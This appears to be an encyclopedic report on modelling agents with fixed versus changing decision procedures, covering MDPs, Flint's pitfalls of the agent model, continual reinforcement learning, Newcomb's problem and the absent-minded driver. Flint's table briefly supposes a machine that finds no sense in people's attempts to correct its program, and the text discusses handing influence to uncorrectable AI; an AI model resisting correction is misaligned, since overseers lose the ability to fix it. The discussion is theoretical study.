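# Modelling AI agents as having fixed internal decision procedures versus context-dependent ones

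## The standard agent model and its fixed decision procedure

In artificial intelligence, economics and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a household robot, a trading firm or a person. Theorists usually model an agent as a decision procedure, a computation that turns the agent's observations into actions. In this model, the procedure is separate from the world it acts on, stays the same while that world changes, and accounts for all of the agent's behaviour. This report calls it the fixed-procedure model. Much of the mathematics of rational choice and machine learning is based on it.

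Real agents fit the fixed-procedure model to varying degrees. Children decide differently as they grow up, engineers replace a program's code, and the same system can behave differently on different tasks. Researchers in several fields have therefore proposed models in which the agent is part of its world, or in which its behaviour depends on context (the task, the setting and the other parties present). These alternatives tend to be more complex or to allow fewer provable results, so it matters where the fixed-procedure model is wrong and by how much.

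### The agent-environment loop

The standard model divides the world into an agent and an environment. The environment sends the agent an observation, the agent sends back an action, the environment changes, and the next observation arrives. In reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, each step also brings a number called the reward, and the aim is to collect as much reward as possible over time. A policy is a rule that maps everything an agent has observed so far to an action, or to probabilities over actions.

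The division between agent and environment works well for two simple machines discussed in Flint (2021), *Pitfalls of the agent model*. The first is a program that plays Atari games. Its environment is the state of the game, its observations are the pixels on the screen, and its actions are the moves the game allows. No move can reach the computer that runs the program. The second is a robot vacuum. Its environment consists of obstacles and patches of dirty floor, its observations are the signals from bumping into a wall, and its actions turn the left and right wheels forwards or backwards at various speeds. The vacuum is a physical object in the room it cleans, so the division is only approximate here, but an engineer loses little by using it.

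Researchers usually model the environment as a Markov decision process, or MDP. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function R(s, a), and a transition function P(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that the next state is s′ if the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. The agent in an MDP observes the state directly, so its policy needs only the current state as input.

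Most real agents can't observe the full state of their environment. Sutton and Barto, in *Partial Observability*, describe the partially observable MDP (POMDP) as an MDP with a set of possible observations and a function giving the probability of each one. The vacuum can detect from a bump that there is a wall in front of it, but not which wall, so a good policy has to use the record of earlier bumps. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) applied techniques from operations research to choosing well under these conditions.

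The MDP is popular largely because of what mathematicians can prove about it. Every MDP has at least one optimal policy that is deterministic and stationary, as Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, point out: it always gives the same action in the same state, whatever the time. A method called dynamic programming finds this policy. It works with the equation

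V(s) = max over a of [ R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) V(s′) ],

where the sum runs over all possible next states s′. V(s) is the most reward that an agent can expect from state s onwards, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Starting from a guess, the method applies the right-hand side again and again until the values settle. The optimal policy then takes, in each state, an action that reaches the maximum.

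### Policies and the procedures behind them

A policy describes an agent's behaviour but not what produces it. Russell and Subramanian's *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* distinguishes an "agent function", an abstract mapping from observations to actions, from the "agent program" that implements it on a machine. In this report's terms, the function is the policy and the program is the decision procedure. Different procedures can yield the same policy. For example, one noughts-and-crosses program might look up each move in a table while another finds the same moves by searching ahead every turn, and an opponent could not tell them apart.

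A decision procedure can also look perfect in theory but produce a bad policy when it runs on a real computer. Russell and Subramanian describe a chess program that finds the best move in any position by searching every line of play to the end. Under tournament rules it would run out of time and lose, because the search doesn't account for the clock, which is part of the environment. They conclude that designers should look for the best program a given machine can run, a standard they call bounded optimality, rather than require the best conceivable action at every instant.

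Whether an agent counts as "fixed" depends on whether the word describes its policy or its decision procedure. A policy defined over complete histories cannot change, since it already assigns an action to every possible history, whereas a decision procedure is a physical computation that can change.

### Separation, constancy and unity

The fixed-procedure model combines three assumptions: separation, constancy and unity. These labels are specific to this reference. An agent may satisfy one assumption while violating another.

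Separation is the assumption that the procedure lies outside the environment and interacts with it only through observations and actions. Writers on AI alignment call the line between the two the Cartesian boundary. Arbital's *Cartesian agent* gives an example in which the assumption fails. A person who drops an anvil on their own head does not receive an observation of the anvil, because it smashes the brain that would have done the observing.

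Constancy is the assumption that the procedure does not change over time. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), Jiajun Fan and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter language model diagnose its own failures on mathematics problems and edit its own weights, the numbers that determine its answers. The model then scored 6.6 points higher on 490 problems it had not seen.

Unity is the assumption that an agent uses the same decision procedure in every context. A purchasing manager who haggles over every invoice at work but never at a market stall violates this assumption, or at least no single attitude to money predicts their behaviour in both places.

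### What depends on a fixed procedure

Flint's essay, published on the AI Alignment Forum in April 2021, is mainly about the agent model's assumption that the environment changes over time while the policy does not. Flint calls this the fixed policy assumption and argues that several disciplines rely on it. Classical reinforcement learning compares candidate policies by running each one and measuring how well it performs. A candidate may act differently at different moments, but the coefficients of its neural network do not change between steps. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a person's goals from their actions, would have far too little evidence if those goals could differ at every step. The rational-actor model of economics likewise assumes that a person's way of choosing stays the same.

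An obvious fix is to let some actions and observations modify the policy. Flint accepts that this is possible but thinks that letting them change any part of the policy, "all the way to the bottom", would undo the basic theorems of all these fields.

The equation for V shows why this is plausible. It values each next state s′ on the assumption that whatever acts there will again take the maximum. If one of today's actions damages or rewrites the procedure so that it picks something worse tomorrow, V(s′) is wrong, and the action with the highest score today may be a mistake. A theorist can try to fix this by including the program in the state. But if the state includes the whole program, it already determines the next action (or its probabilities), so there is nothing left to maximise over and the model only describes a machine running.

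Reinforcement learning systems change their networks constantly during training, but the result is a fixed policy. In *Rethinking the Foundations for Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Bowling and Elelimy (2025) describe the field as aiming at "artifacts", representations of knowledge that have no place in time, such as a finished policy. A training phase produces the artifact and a testing phase scores it. The program that reached human-level play at Atari followed this pattern, as did AlphaGo, the Go program that beat the world champion Lee Sedol. Bowling and Elelimy add that the field's habits reinforce each other. Seeking an optimal policy requires an environment that has one, which suggests an MDP, and the usual test environments are games that restart, where such a policy plainly exists.

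The assumption is still reasonable, and it is often true of the system being modelled. Computers correct their own memory errors, and Flint's vacuum runs the same program every time its owner switches it on. *Position* (Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi, 2026), which otherwise argues against fixed policies, gives the example of a checkers engine that has provably solved the game and would not benefit from further learning. It concedes that a fixed policy is enough wherever the environment is simple enough for the agent to represent and master with the resources it has. The assumption has had a different benefit in economics. Russell and Subramanian note that treating buyers and sellers as perfectly rational lets economists prove theorems about markets in equilibrium, even though no real buyer has the time or brainpower the theorems assume.

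### Flint's twelve pitfalls

Flint asks what happens when someone applies the agent model where it does not hold, and sorts the answers by who is modelling and who or what is being modelled. A person or a machine can model itself, another of its own kind, or one of the other kind. This gives six scenarios, across which Flint identifies twelve pitfalls.

| Who models whom | What goes wrong, according to Flint |
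|---|---|
| A person, themselves | Fighting an inner self that seems unable to change; putting off a task in the belief that one will be just as ready to do it later |
| A person, another person | Hating someone as the unalterable source of a harm; in Newcomb's problem, a puzzle about a choice that others have already predicted, writing oneself off as the type that loses |
| A person, a machine | Believing that people must hand over influence to an AI at a single moment; neglecting sensors, motors and hardware; asking "what would I do in its place?" when a designer could just pick the design that works best |
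| A machine, itself | Attributing its own hardware errors to the environment; missing the effects of its actions on its own program |
| A machine, a person | Fitting unchanging values to people who change; finding no sense in a person's attempts to correct the machine's program |
| A machine, another machine | Choosing conflict where negotiation could have changed the other's behaviour |

These arguments rest on imagined cases, and some are stronger than others. People procrastinate for many reasons, which may not include a mistaken theory of the self. The pitfalls in the last three rows arise only for a machine that itself represents agents using the agent model. As Flint says, engineers who use that model to design a vacuum do not necessarily build the model into it.

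The hand-off pitfall bears most directly on how people build AI, and Rohin Shah used it as the illustration when he summarised the essay in a comment beneath it. Flint describes an engineer who expects a future AI system to be an agent once it is deployed. The engineer correctly infers that the system will influence the future, but wrongly concludes that it must contain an unchanging decision algorithm, and so builds it with one. Because nobody can revise the algorithm afterwards, influence passes to the machine as soon as it is built. The engineer must then either solve a wide array of philosophical and technical problems before the first such system exists, or release a powerful system without knowing whether people would approve of what it does. Flint regards this as a false dilemma that is self-fulfilling, because the builders make unchangeable machines only for want of considering any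 other kind.

Current practice partly supports this. Behdin and colleagues find that most deployed reinforcement learning systems are still "train-then-fix", meaning that their makers train them, freeze them, and retrain them when performance drops. They also describe exceptions. Cursor Tab suggests a programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Its makers use data on which suggestions users accept to produce a new model every hour and a half to two hours. With this method, it showed 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. In 2021, the ride-hailing company Lyft introduced a system that keeps learning from live results how to match drivers with passengers. Behdin and colleagues credit it with millions of additional rides and over $30 million in extra revenue a year.

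So the single hand-off is a design choice, as Flint thought, but it is less clear that avoiding it escapes the dilemma. Both systems have narrow jobs, their success can be measured within seconds or hours, and the companies that own them can switch them off. With a more powerful system that kept updating itself, people might still hand over influence at one moment, but to a learning rule instead of a finished policy. The Lyft engineers remarked that "trusting an algorithm that can update itself is difficult", and they ran extensive experiments before the worldwide launch. A system that people can keep correcting would answer the worry, but a system can keep changing without people being able to correct it.

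### Is context just another input?

A defender of the fixed-procedure model can reply that these examples are badly described, because any context that affects behaviour can be treated as an input to the procedure. The purchasing manager then follows a single rule, which is to haggle at work but not at the market. The learning system also follows a single rule, though a long one, which specifies how to act after any given sequence of experiences. Some fixed function fits whatever an agent does.

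Mathematically, even an agent that learns can be described as having a fixed decision procedure. *A Definition of Continual Reinforcement Learning* (Abel, Precup and colleagues, 2023) defines an agent as a function from histories (finite sequences of actions and observations) to probabilities over the next action, and makes no real distinction between an agent and a policy. By this definition, a system that adjusts its weights after every observation is a single, unchanging function.

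The same paper also proves that any agent can be described as switching between simpler agents. Abel and colleagues call a set of these simpler agents a basis, and a learning rule selects one member of the basis after each history. For any agent in any environment, there are infinitely many bases that do not contain the agent itself and from which some learning rule reproduces its behaviour exactly. For example, an agent that goes left on odd steps and right on even ones can be described as a single function of the step count or as an agent that keeps switching between "always left" and "always right". Since every agent has both a fixed description and a switching one, the existence of either does not show whether the agent is really fixed or changeable.

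Both descriptions are always available, so the most useful test for choosing between them is how well each predicts behaviour in new circumstances. A function over histories covers every possible case, but past behaviour shows its output only for histories that have occurred, and outside games that restart, those never recur. Bowling and Elelimy remark that their readers can never return to the state they were in before reading the remark. Saying that an agent is some fixed function of its whole history therefore rules out no future behaviour. Predictions require further assumptions, such as that the weights will be the same tomorrow or that the goals are the same at work as at home. Constancy and unity are assumptions of this kind, and they can be false.

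An observer can test the assumption of a fixed decision procedure by fitting one model to an agent's behaviour in some contexts, then comparing its predictions in other contexts with those of a model that allows the procedure to vary by context. The context-dependent model will not always predict better, because it has more free parameters and so needs more data and can overfit noise. It may also make no prediction for a context that nobody has yet observed.

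Separation requires a different check, which is whether anything affects the agent's behaviour without passing through its observations. Suppose two robot vacuums have identical records of bumps and turns, and the manufacturer installs new software on one of them. When they next meet the same wall, they turn in different directions. No function from bumps to wheel speeds can describe both machines, because the cause of the difference did not come through the bump sensor. Alongside the anvil, Arbital gives the human example of eating a certain kind of mushroom, which can change how a person thinks whatever it tastes like.

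The defender can still move the boundary between agent and environment so that the software update counts as an observation. The fixed rule "run whatever program arrived last" then covers both vacuums. This rule is true but almost useless to an engineer, because every prediction now depends on what the program contains.

Researchers disagree about where to draw the boundary. *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (2025) holds that calling a system an agent always relies on a frame of four arbitrary commitments, among them where the agent ends and which changes in its behaviour count as meaningful adaptation. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) objects that this would make agency a property of the observer's perspective rather than an objective feature of the system. The test for separation works on either view, because once someone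 has chosen a boundary, it is a question of fact whether anything besides the listed observations and actions crosses it.

### Replacing the model or repairing it

Flint calls for a "post-agent model" of whatever exerts influence over the future. The essay draws heavily on the embedded agency programme of Scott Garrabrant and Abram Demski, who study agents as physical parts of the world they act on, but Flint wants to replace the agent model rather than adapt it to that setting. This is partly because of the listed pitfalls and partly because Flint worries that people who use one frame for everything stop noticing it, mistake its limits for limits of the world, and then build machines to match.

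Flint does not say what the new model would be. This makes the case for replacing the existing model hard to assess, since there are no predictions or theorems yet to compare with its own. A companion post from the day before, *beware over use of the agent model*, calls the existing model a good abstraction and ends by asking readers to suggest a second lens.

Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan also object that the field treats learning as a search that ends when the agent finds a solution, but they still consider reinforcement learning a good candidate for a general science of agents. Bowling and Elelimy propose the most developed repair. They drop the MDP and assume only that the environment responds in some way to the history so far. In their two-layer agent, a learning rule, σ, uses the whole history to select a simpler rule, π, which then picks the action from the agent's current summary of that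 history. They replace optimality with "hindsight rationality". At each step, the agent's regret is how much more reward it could have expected over the following stretch had it altered its choice of π in some systematic way, for instance by always using one particular π. The agent is hindsight rational if, for every alteration on a given list, its average regret shrinks towards zero.

This is some evidence against the strong reading of Flint's claim, on which the theory collapses once the policy may change, because there can be a usable standard of success without a fixed optimal policy. However, as Bowling and Elelimy acknowledge, the regrets do not rank agents from better to worse, because agents that act differently end up in different situations, and their regrets are then not comparable. The new theory also keeps the same boundary between agent and environment and holds σ fixed, so,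 like the old theory, it does not cover events that alter the learning rule.

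## Newcomb's problem and the absent-minded driver

In the standard agent model, a decision procedure affects the world only through the actions it produces. Two puzzles from decision theory describe agents for whom this seems to be false. In Newcomb's problem, someone has studied how the agent decides and arranged its situation accordingly before it acts. In the absent-minded driver problem, an agent faces the same choice at two places it cannot tell apart, so changing its mind at one may also change its mind at the other. In both puzzles, an agent that evaluates each act at the time of acting can earn less than one that commits to a policy in advance.

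### Newcomb's problem

In Newcomb's problem, a participant faces two boxes. One is transparent and holds $1,000, and the other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. They may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing"). A predictor who has been right in 99% of earlier cases has already examined the participant, and has put the million in the opaque box only if the prediction was one-boxing. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed the puzzle in print in 1969, and philosophers still disagree about the answer.

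Evidential decision theory ranks acts by what they are evidence for. It weights each outcome by its probability given that the participant takes the act:

One box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000

Two boxes: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Causal decision theory ranks acts by what they cause. The money is already in place, so the choice cannot change it. If q is the probability that the million is there, one-boxing is worth $1,000,000q and two-boxing is worth $1,000,000q + $1,000. The theory therefore ranks two-boxing higher whatever q is.

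These answers conflict even when the predictor is far from perfect. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, calculates that taking one box has the higher evidential expected value whenever the predictor's accuracy exceeds 50.05%. Nozick presumed that everyone would take both boxes if the predictor were right only 60% of the time, but Neal expects many people would still take one.

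The puzzle challenges the assumption of separation. In the last section, a software update changed a robot vacuum's behaviour without passing through its observations. Here information leaks in the other direction, because the predictor learns how the participant decides before the participant acts. An agent that used the equation for V would take both boxes, because the equation takes the current state as given and the other box adds $1,000 whether the opaque box is full or empty.

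### Three formulas on one graph

A causal graph has an arrow from each variable to the variables it directly affects. It can be used to distinguish learning a variable's value from setting it. Seeing a barometer fall is a reason to expect a storm, but pushing its needle down by hand is not. Statisticians call learning the value "conditioning" and setting it "intervening", and write an intervention that sets D to d as do(D = d).

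MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli (2023), in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs*, add a second node for each variable in a causal graph. This node, the variable's mechanism, fixes how the variable depends on whatever points to it. The mechanism of a decision D is the agent's decision rule, written D̃, which is the agent's whole policy if it has only one decision to make. In the resulting mechanised causal graph, the decision rule can be a cause or an effect, like any other node.

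In the graph of Newcomb's problem, the decision D and the prediction P both point to the payoff U. The decision rule D̃ points to D and also to the mechanism of the prediction, because the predictor's forecast depends on the rule the participant follows. No arrow joins D and P, which agree because D̃ is a common cause of both.

Each decision theory then amounts to a different calculation on this graph. E[U | …] stands for the expected payoff given what follows the bar, and obs for whatever the agent has observed:

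Evidential: E[U | D = d, obs]

Causal: E[U | do(D = d), obs]

Functional: E[U | do(D̃ = d̃)]

The evidential formula conditions on the act. Learning that D is "one box" gives evidence about D̃, and so about the prediction, which raises the expected payoff of one-boxing. The causal formula intervenes on the act. This cuts the arrow from D̃ to D, so the act gives no evidence about the prediction, and the formula favours taking both boxes for the extra $1,000. The functional formula intervenes on the decision rule, which affects the payoff through both the act and the prediction, so it favours one-boxing.

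Functional decision theory is named for the idea that an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision function everywhere that function runs. MacDermott and colleagues therefore pair the formula with a "logical" notion of cause, in which changing a function changes every copy of it. Using this notion makes no difference in Newcomb's problem, but it does when an agent plays a prisoner's dilemma against a copy of itself.

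### When both boxes are transparent

Suppose now that both boxes are transparent, and that the predictor has put in the million only after predicting that the participant would take one box on seeing it there. The participant sees the million.

The graph gains an arrow from P to D, because the participant now observes the result of the prediction before deciding. The evidential formula conditions on that observation. Once the participant knows that the box is full, the act carries no further news about it, and $1,001,000 is better than $1,000,000. The causal formula gives the same answer. Only the functional formula leaves out what the participant has seen, and it compares whole rules as they looked beforehand:

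One box if the million is there, otherwise both: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010

Both boxes always: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,001,000 = $11,000

Evidential and causal reasoners can do these calculations too. As MacDermott and colleagues point out, either would commit to one-boxing if given the chance before the predictor examined them. An agent that acts as it would have committed to act gets the same money without the commitment. Doing so requires two changes to the causal formula. The agent must choose a rule instead of an act, and it must stop conditioning on what it observes. A participant who chooses a rule but still takes the full box as given will choose the rule that takes both boxes, since the rule can no longer affect the prediction. Theorists call choice without this conditioning "updateless". In this report, policy selection includes being updateless.

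| Theory | What it calculates with | Opaque box | Both transparent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential | Conditions on the act and on observations | One box | Two boxes |
| Causal | Intervenes on the act, conditions on observations | Two boxes | Two boxes |
| Updateless evidential | Conditions on the rule | One box | One box |
| Updateless causal | Intervenes on the rule | One box | One box |
| Functional | Intervenes on the rule, with logical causes | One box | One box |

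The table, which follows MacDermott and colleagues, shows that updateless choice explains the result in the transparent case and that logical causation is not needed.

MacDermott and colleagues have the predictor forecast what the participant would do on seeing a full box. This is a fact about the participant's rule, and it holds whether or not the box turns out to be full. It avoids a contradiction that can arise if the predictor forecasts the participant's actual act. For example, no such forecast could be accurate for a participant who takes one box only if the million is missing. If the predictor forecasts one box, it fills the box and the participant takes both. If it forecasts two, it leaves the box empty and the participant takes one.

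### The absent-minded driver

An agent can face a related problem without a predictor. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall*, by the economists Piccione and Rubinstein (1997), describes a driver sitting in a bar, planning the trip home. The first exit from the highway leads to a disastrous area, which is worth 0, and the second leads home, which is worth 4. A driver who passes both exits must spend the night in a motel, which is worth 1. The exits look the same, and the driver will not remember having passed one.

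Since nothing distinguishes the exits, the driver's policy consists of a single number, the probability p of continuing at an exit. The driver reaches the motel with probability p² and home with probability p(1 − p), so the policy is worth

p² × 1 + p(1 − p) × 4 = 4p − 3p².

Always exiting is worth 0 and always continuing is worth 1. No deterministic policy leads home, because the driver would have to act differently at the two exits. The best policy continues with probability 2/3 and is worth 4/3. In a Markov decision process, by contrast, some deterministic policy is always optimal. Piccione and Rubinstein give a proof by the mathematician John Isbell that random choice can beat every deterministic plan only if the agent may meet the same situation twice on one journey without knowing it.

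The trouble starts when the driver reaches an exit and thinks again. Every trip passes the first exit and two thirds of trips go on to the second, so out of every five arrivals at an exit, three are at the first. The driver should therefore believe with probability 3/5 that this is the first exit. Suppose the driver now picks a new probability p, for this exit and any later one. From the first exit it is worth 4p − 3p², as before, and from the second it is worth p × 1 + (1 − p) × 4 = 4 − 3p. The average is

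3/5 × (4p − 3p²) + 2/5 × (4 − 3p) = 8/5 + (6/5)p − (9/5)p².

This is highest at p = 1/3, where it equals 9/5, while keeping to the plan gives 8/5. The driver now prefers a different policy, even though they knew in the bar that they would reach an exit and they still want the same things.

The new policy is worse. Judged from the bar, continuing with probability 1/3 has an expected payoff of 4/3 − 1/3 = 1, a quarter less than the plan's. The driver would also have reason to revise this policy. A driver who continues with probability 1/3 should believe with probability 3/4 that this is the first exit, and under that belief the best p is 1/2. Only p = 4/9 is optimal under the belief it implies. Piccione and Rubinstein call it the only "time consistent" strategy, but its expected payoff from the bar is about 1.19, still less than 4/3.

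The calculation at the exit treats the driver's location as independent of the driver's choice. But the belief of 3/5 assumes that the driver followed the old plan at any earlier exit. If the same reasoning occurs at every exit, it occurs at the first one, and the driver never reaches the second under the old plan. Being at the second exit therefore depends on the driver's acts. Piccione and Rubinstein observe that the standard theory of expected utility, as the statistician Leonard Savage formulated it, requires states of the world that do not depend on the agent's acts.

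### Varying one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, accept that the driver weighs different things in the bar and on the road, but deny that there is any paradox. They argue that a driver at one exit can decide only what to do there. The driver should therefore hold behaviour at the other exit to the original plan and vary only the present act:

Exit: 3/5 × 0 + 2/5 × 4 = 8/5

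Continue: 3/5 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 2/5 × 1 = 8/5

The two acts are worth the same, so the driver has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein had included the same calculation in their own paper and thanked Aumann for helping to shape it. They also proved that any plan that is best in advance passes this one-at-a-time test, provided the agent may choose at random.

Without a random device, the best plan is to continue at both exits, but this plan fails the test. A driver who follows it will think that each exit is equally likely to be the present one, and will calculate that exiting here is worth 2 while continuing is worth 1. Always exiting also fails, since a driver with that policy must be at the first exit and could get home by continuing just once. Replying to their critics in *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, Piccione and Rubinstein (1997) insist that the puzzle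 is strongest in this version, and that rationality does not require a driver to have a coin.

A bad policy can also pass the test. In another of Piccione and Rubinstein's examples, a person moves left or right twice and forgets the first move before making the second. Going right both times is best. But someone who expects to go left the second time gains nothing by going right the first time, so going left both times also passes the test.

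Aumann and colleagues regard it as wizardry to suppose that a driver at one exit could control what happens at the other. Piccione and Rubinstein ask in return what "mysterious psychic process" convinces the driver that a change of mind will happen only once, even though the circumstances at the other exit will be identical. A driver with one unchanging decision procedure will do the same at both exits. Under the one-at-a-time test, the driver ignores this while deliberating and so arrives back at the original plan.

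Wei Dai, who developed an early form of updateless decision theory, proposes a simpler approach in a 2009 post that is also called *The Absent-Minded Driver*. At each exit, the driver should remember or recompute the plan made at the bar and carry it out. This works with or without a coin, and it never selects an inferior plan. Wei Dai concedes in the discussion below the post that the approach doesn't use the probability of being at the first exit, which seems like something a good reasoner should care about.

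### Sleeping Beauty and the designer's view

The driver's belief of 3/5 is open to dispute. In the Sleeping Beauty problem, experimenters put a woman to sleep and toss a fair coin. They wake her once if it lands heads and twice if tails, and make her forget the first waking before the second. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions a third of the wakings follow heads. "Halfers" say 1/2, because the coin is fair and she knew all along that she would wake.

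Schwarz (2008), in *The Absentminded Driver*, argues that the driver's paradox depends on the thirder's way of counting. The thirder gets 3/5 by counting every arrival at an exit equally. A halfer would give each complete trip the probability it had in the bar, which is 1/3 for ending at the first exit, 2/9 for home and 4/9 for the motel. A driver who does this still expects a payoff of 4/3 on the road, so the paradox does not arise.

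The halfer's method can also lead an agent to accept bets that lose money on average. Piccione and Rubinstein consider an agent who meets the same situation once after heads and twice after tails, and who, like a halfer, divides the probability of each course of events among its occasions. On every occasion, someone offers a bet that pays the agent $1.10 after heads and costs $1 after tails. The agent assigns heads a probability of 1/2, so it values the bet at 5 cents and accepts each time. It wins $1.10 after heads but loses $2 over the two bets after tails, for an average loss of 45 cents.

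Flint uses a version of Sleeping Beauty in which the sleeper is an AI system that others may copy. It illustrates the pitfall of asking what one would do in a machine's place instead of picking the design that works best. A designer looking from outside can choose easily, without a view about which waking or which exit the agent is at. With the bets, a design that always accepts loses 45 cents on average, while one that always refuses loses nothing. With the driver, the designer maximises the expected payoff, 4p − 3p², by setting p = 2/3.

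This is policy selection by another person, and it is good advice for anyone who can follow it. But the designer must still decide what counts as a good result, and part of the old dispute can return in that decision. Suppose the designer wants the system to state an accurate probability of heads. The best answer is 1/3 if the designer scores it once per waking, and 1/2 if the designer first averages the scores within each experiment, so that every coin toss counts equally.

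### What the predictor can read

Flint's list of pitfalls also includes Newcomb's problem. A person who thinks of themselves as a fixed procedure may reason that they cannot change being a causal thinker, that the predictor has foreseen this and left the opaque box empty, and that they may as well take both boxes. Flint answers that people contain no unchanging procedure, and that such an accurate predictor would have known this.

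Functional decision theorists also reject this resignation, but for a very different reason. They think that the participant has a procedure and the predictor has read it, but that the participant is wrong to regard it as already settled, like their height. On this view, the participant is carrying out that procedure as they deliberate, so their choice determines its output and therefore what an accurate predictor will have foreseen.

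Flint's reading does not explain how the predictor is right 99% of the time. Something about the participant at the time of the examination must carry information about the later choice. If people later changed their minds in ways that nothing had indicated beforehand, the predictor's accuracy would drop. If a participant chooses by tossing a fair coin in front of the boxes, a predictor who cannot foresee the toss has only a 50% chance of being right. Nozick excluded this case by stipulating that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty for anyone who decides at random.

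The predictor might instead foresee the change, for example that a participant who now favours two boxes will favour one after an hour's thought. The predictor then relies on knowing how the participant responds to an hour's thought, so that response has to be stable enough to predict. Policy selection therefore still requires the agent's policy to stay fixed after the prediction, although the agent's opinions and even its current procedure may change.

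The driver needs the same stability. Piccione and Rubinstein imagine that a program chooses for the driver at each exit, and that before acting on its output the driver can type N to replace it with a program that continues with a different probability. If the program follows the plan from the bar, which continues with probability 2/3, and the driver assumes they did not replace it at any earlier exit, the calculation that gave 9/5 against 8/5 favours switching to 1/3. But every trip begins at the first exit, so the driver would type N there, and the new program would control both exits and have an expected payoff of 1. A driver who trusts this calculation and can reprogram the car therefore does worse than one who cannot reprogram it.

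So the driver does well to use the fixed-procedure model as long as the driver applies it to the policy, and constancy is worth a third of a point. Piccione and Rubinstein mention an application, which they credit to Isbell, where such constancy comes naturally. An organisation has many agents who act at different times and cannot communicate, so it gives them all the same simple instruction. MacDermott and colleagues expect Newcomb's problem to be more relevant to AI systems than to people, because others can inspect or copy a system's source code or weights.

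### The defence of two-boxing

Most one-boxers leave with a million dollars and most two-boxers with a thousand. One-boxers ask, "If you're so smart, why ain'cha rich?" Causal theorists reply that the predictor set out the money before anyone chose, and that the two-boxers took all the money available to them. Nozick imagined a friend who stands behind the boxes and can see into the opaque one. Whether that box is full or empty, the friend will hope that the participant takes both.

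Neal defends this view with a series of comparisons, beginning with the "smoking lesion". Suppose that smoking is harmless, but that a lesion causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Smoking is then a sign of cancer, yet nearly everyone agrees that a person who enjoys it should smoke. Evidential theorists can agree too, because the desire is already evidence of the lesion and smoking adds no more. Neal therefore changes the story so that everyone wants to smoke and the lesion affects which decision rule people follow. The desire no longer indicates who has the lesion, so choosing to smoke provides new evidence of it. The evidential calculation now favours abstaining, but Neal would still smoke.

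The next comparison is an "impersonal" Newcomb problem, in which the predictor fills every participant's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and otherwise fills none. Participants know that the majority is, say, 80%, but not which choice it favours. A participant who feels typical should take their own choice as 80% likely to match the majority's. The evidential values are then $800,000 for one box and $201,000 for two. But two-boxers always get $1,000 more than one-boxers in the same population. They get $1,001,000 rather than $1,000,000 if the majority takes one box, and $1,000 rather than nothing if the majority takes two.

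A one-boxer can object that this example omits the most important feature of the original problem, that the predictor judges each person separately. Neal answers by describing a predictor who does this by ordinary means. The participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the two groups differ in religion, reading, food and perhaps in how they approach such puzzles. The predictor uses church lists or library records to sort people into categories, then forecasts that each person will choose as most of their category does. Such a predictor might be right 80% of the time, well above the 50.05% that the evidential argument requires. But taking one box does not move anyone into a different category, so Neal concludes that participants should take both.

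Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, asks which theory a policy-maker should promote if they could bring a whole population to follow it, for instance through education. Sjölander's model treats a person's decision theory as a variable that may or may not affect the prediction. Let Δ be the difference that it makes, meaning the probability that the predictor forecasts two-boxing if everyone follows causal theory, minus the same probability if everyone follows evidential theory. Causal theory always gains the small sum x and loses the large sum z in a proportion Δ of cases. It therefore does better on average only if

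Δ < x/z,

which is 0.001 for the usual sums. If the switch to causal theory makes the predictor even one percentage point more likely to expect two-boxing, it costs people $10,000 on average to gain $1,000.

Accuracy alone does not determine Δ. A predictor who uses only age, sex and education could be highly accurate in a population where these strongly influence how people reason. But teaching everyone a new decision theory would not change the predictions based on these traits, so Δ would be zero and causal theory would do better. A predictor who watches eye movements or brain activity might detect the new way of thinking, and then Δ could be close to 1. Sjölander also proves that causal theory does at least as well as evidential theory whenever people's beliefs are correct and their decision theory affects their payoff only through their acts. Newcomb's problem is an exception only if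 Δ is not zero.

This condition also applies to policy selection. MacDermott and colleagues draw a graph with an arrow from the decision rule to the way the prediction is made, and because of that arrow, an agent benefits from intervening on the rule. Neal's predictor requires a different graph, in which a person's background influences both their rule and the prediction, but the rule does not affect the prediction. An updateless causal reasoner who intervenes on the rule in this graph takes both boxes, while an updateless evidential reasoner may still take one.

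The implication of functional theory here is unclear because it depends on whether the people in the predictor's records count as running the participant's own decision function. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that no one has a formal theory of logical causation that could settle such a question. An experimenter could in principle test for physical causation by assigning decision rules to people at random and observing what the predictor does, but nobody knows what the corresponding experiment for logical causation would be. MacDermott and colleagues suggest that updateless evidential theory, which does not need logical causation, is probably an adequate substitute for most purposes.

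Neal argues that near-perfect prediction would require the predictor to simulate the participant's thoughts in detail, which is far beyond present technology. If a mind consists in what it does rather than what it is made of, the simulation would be conscious, and a participant could not tell whether they were the original or the simulation. Even causal decision theory would then favour taking one box. If the participant is equally likely to be either and cares only about what the original wins, taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in the $1 million and a 50% chance of forgoing $1,000. Neal finds that if the predictor relies on several imperfect simulations, the participant may do best to choose at random, as the absent-minded driver does.

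## AIXI, an ideal agent that stands outside its world

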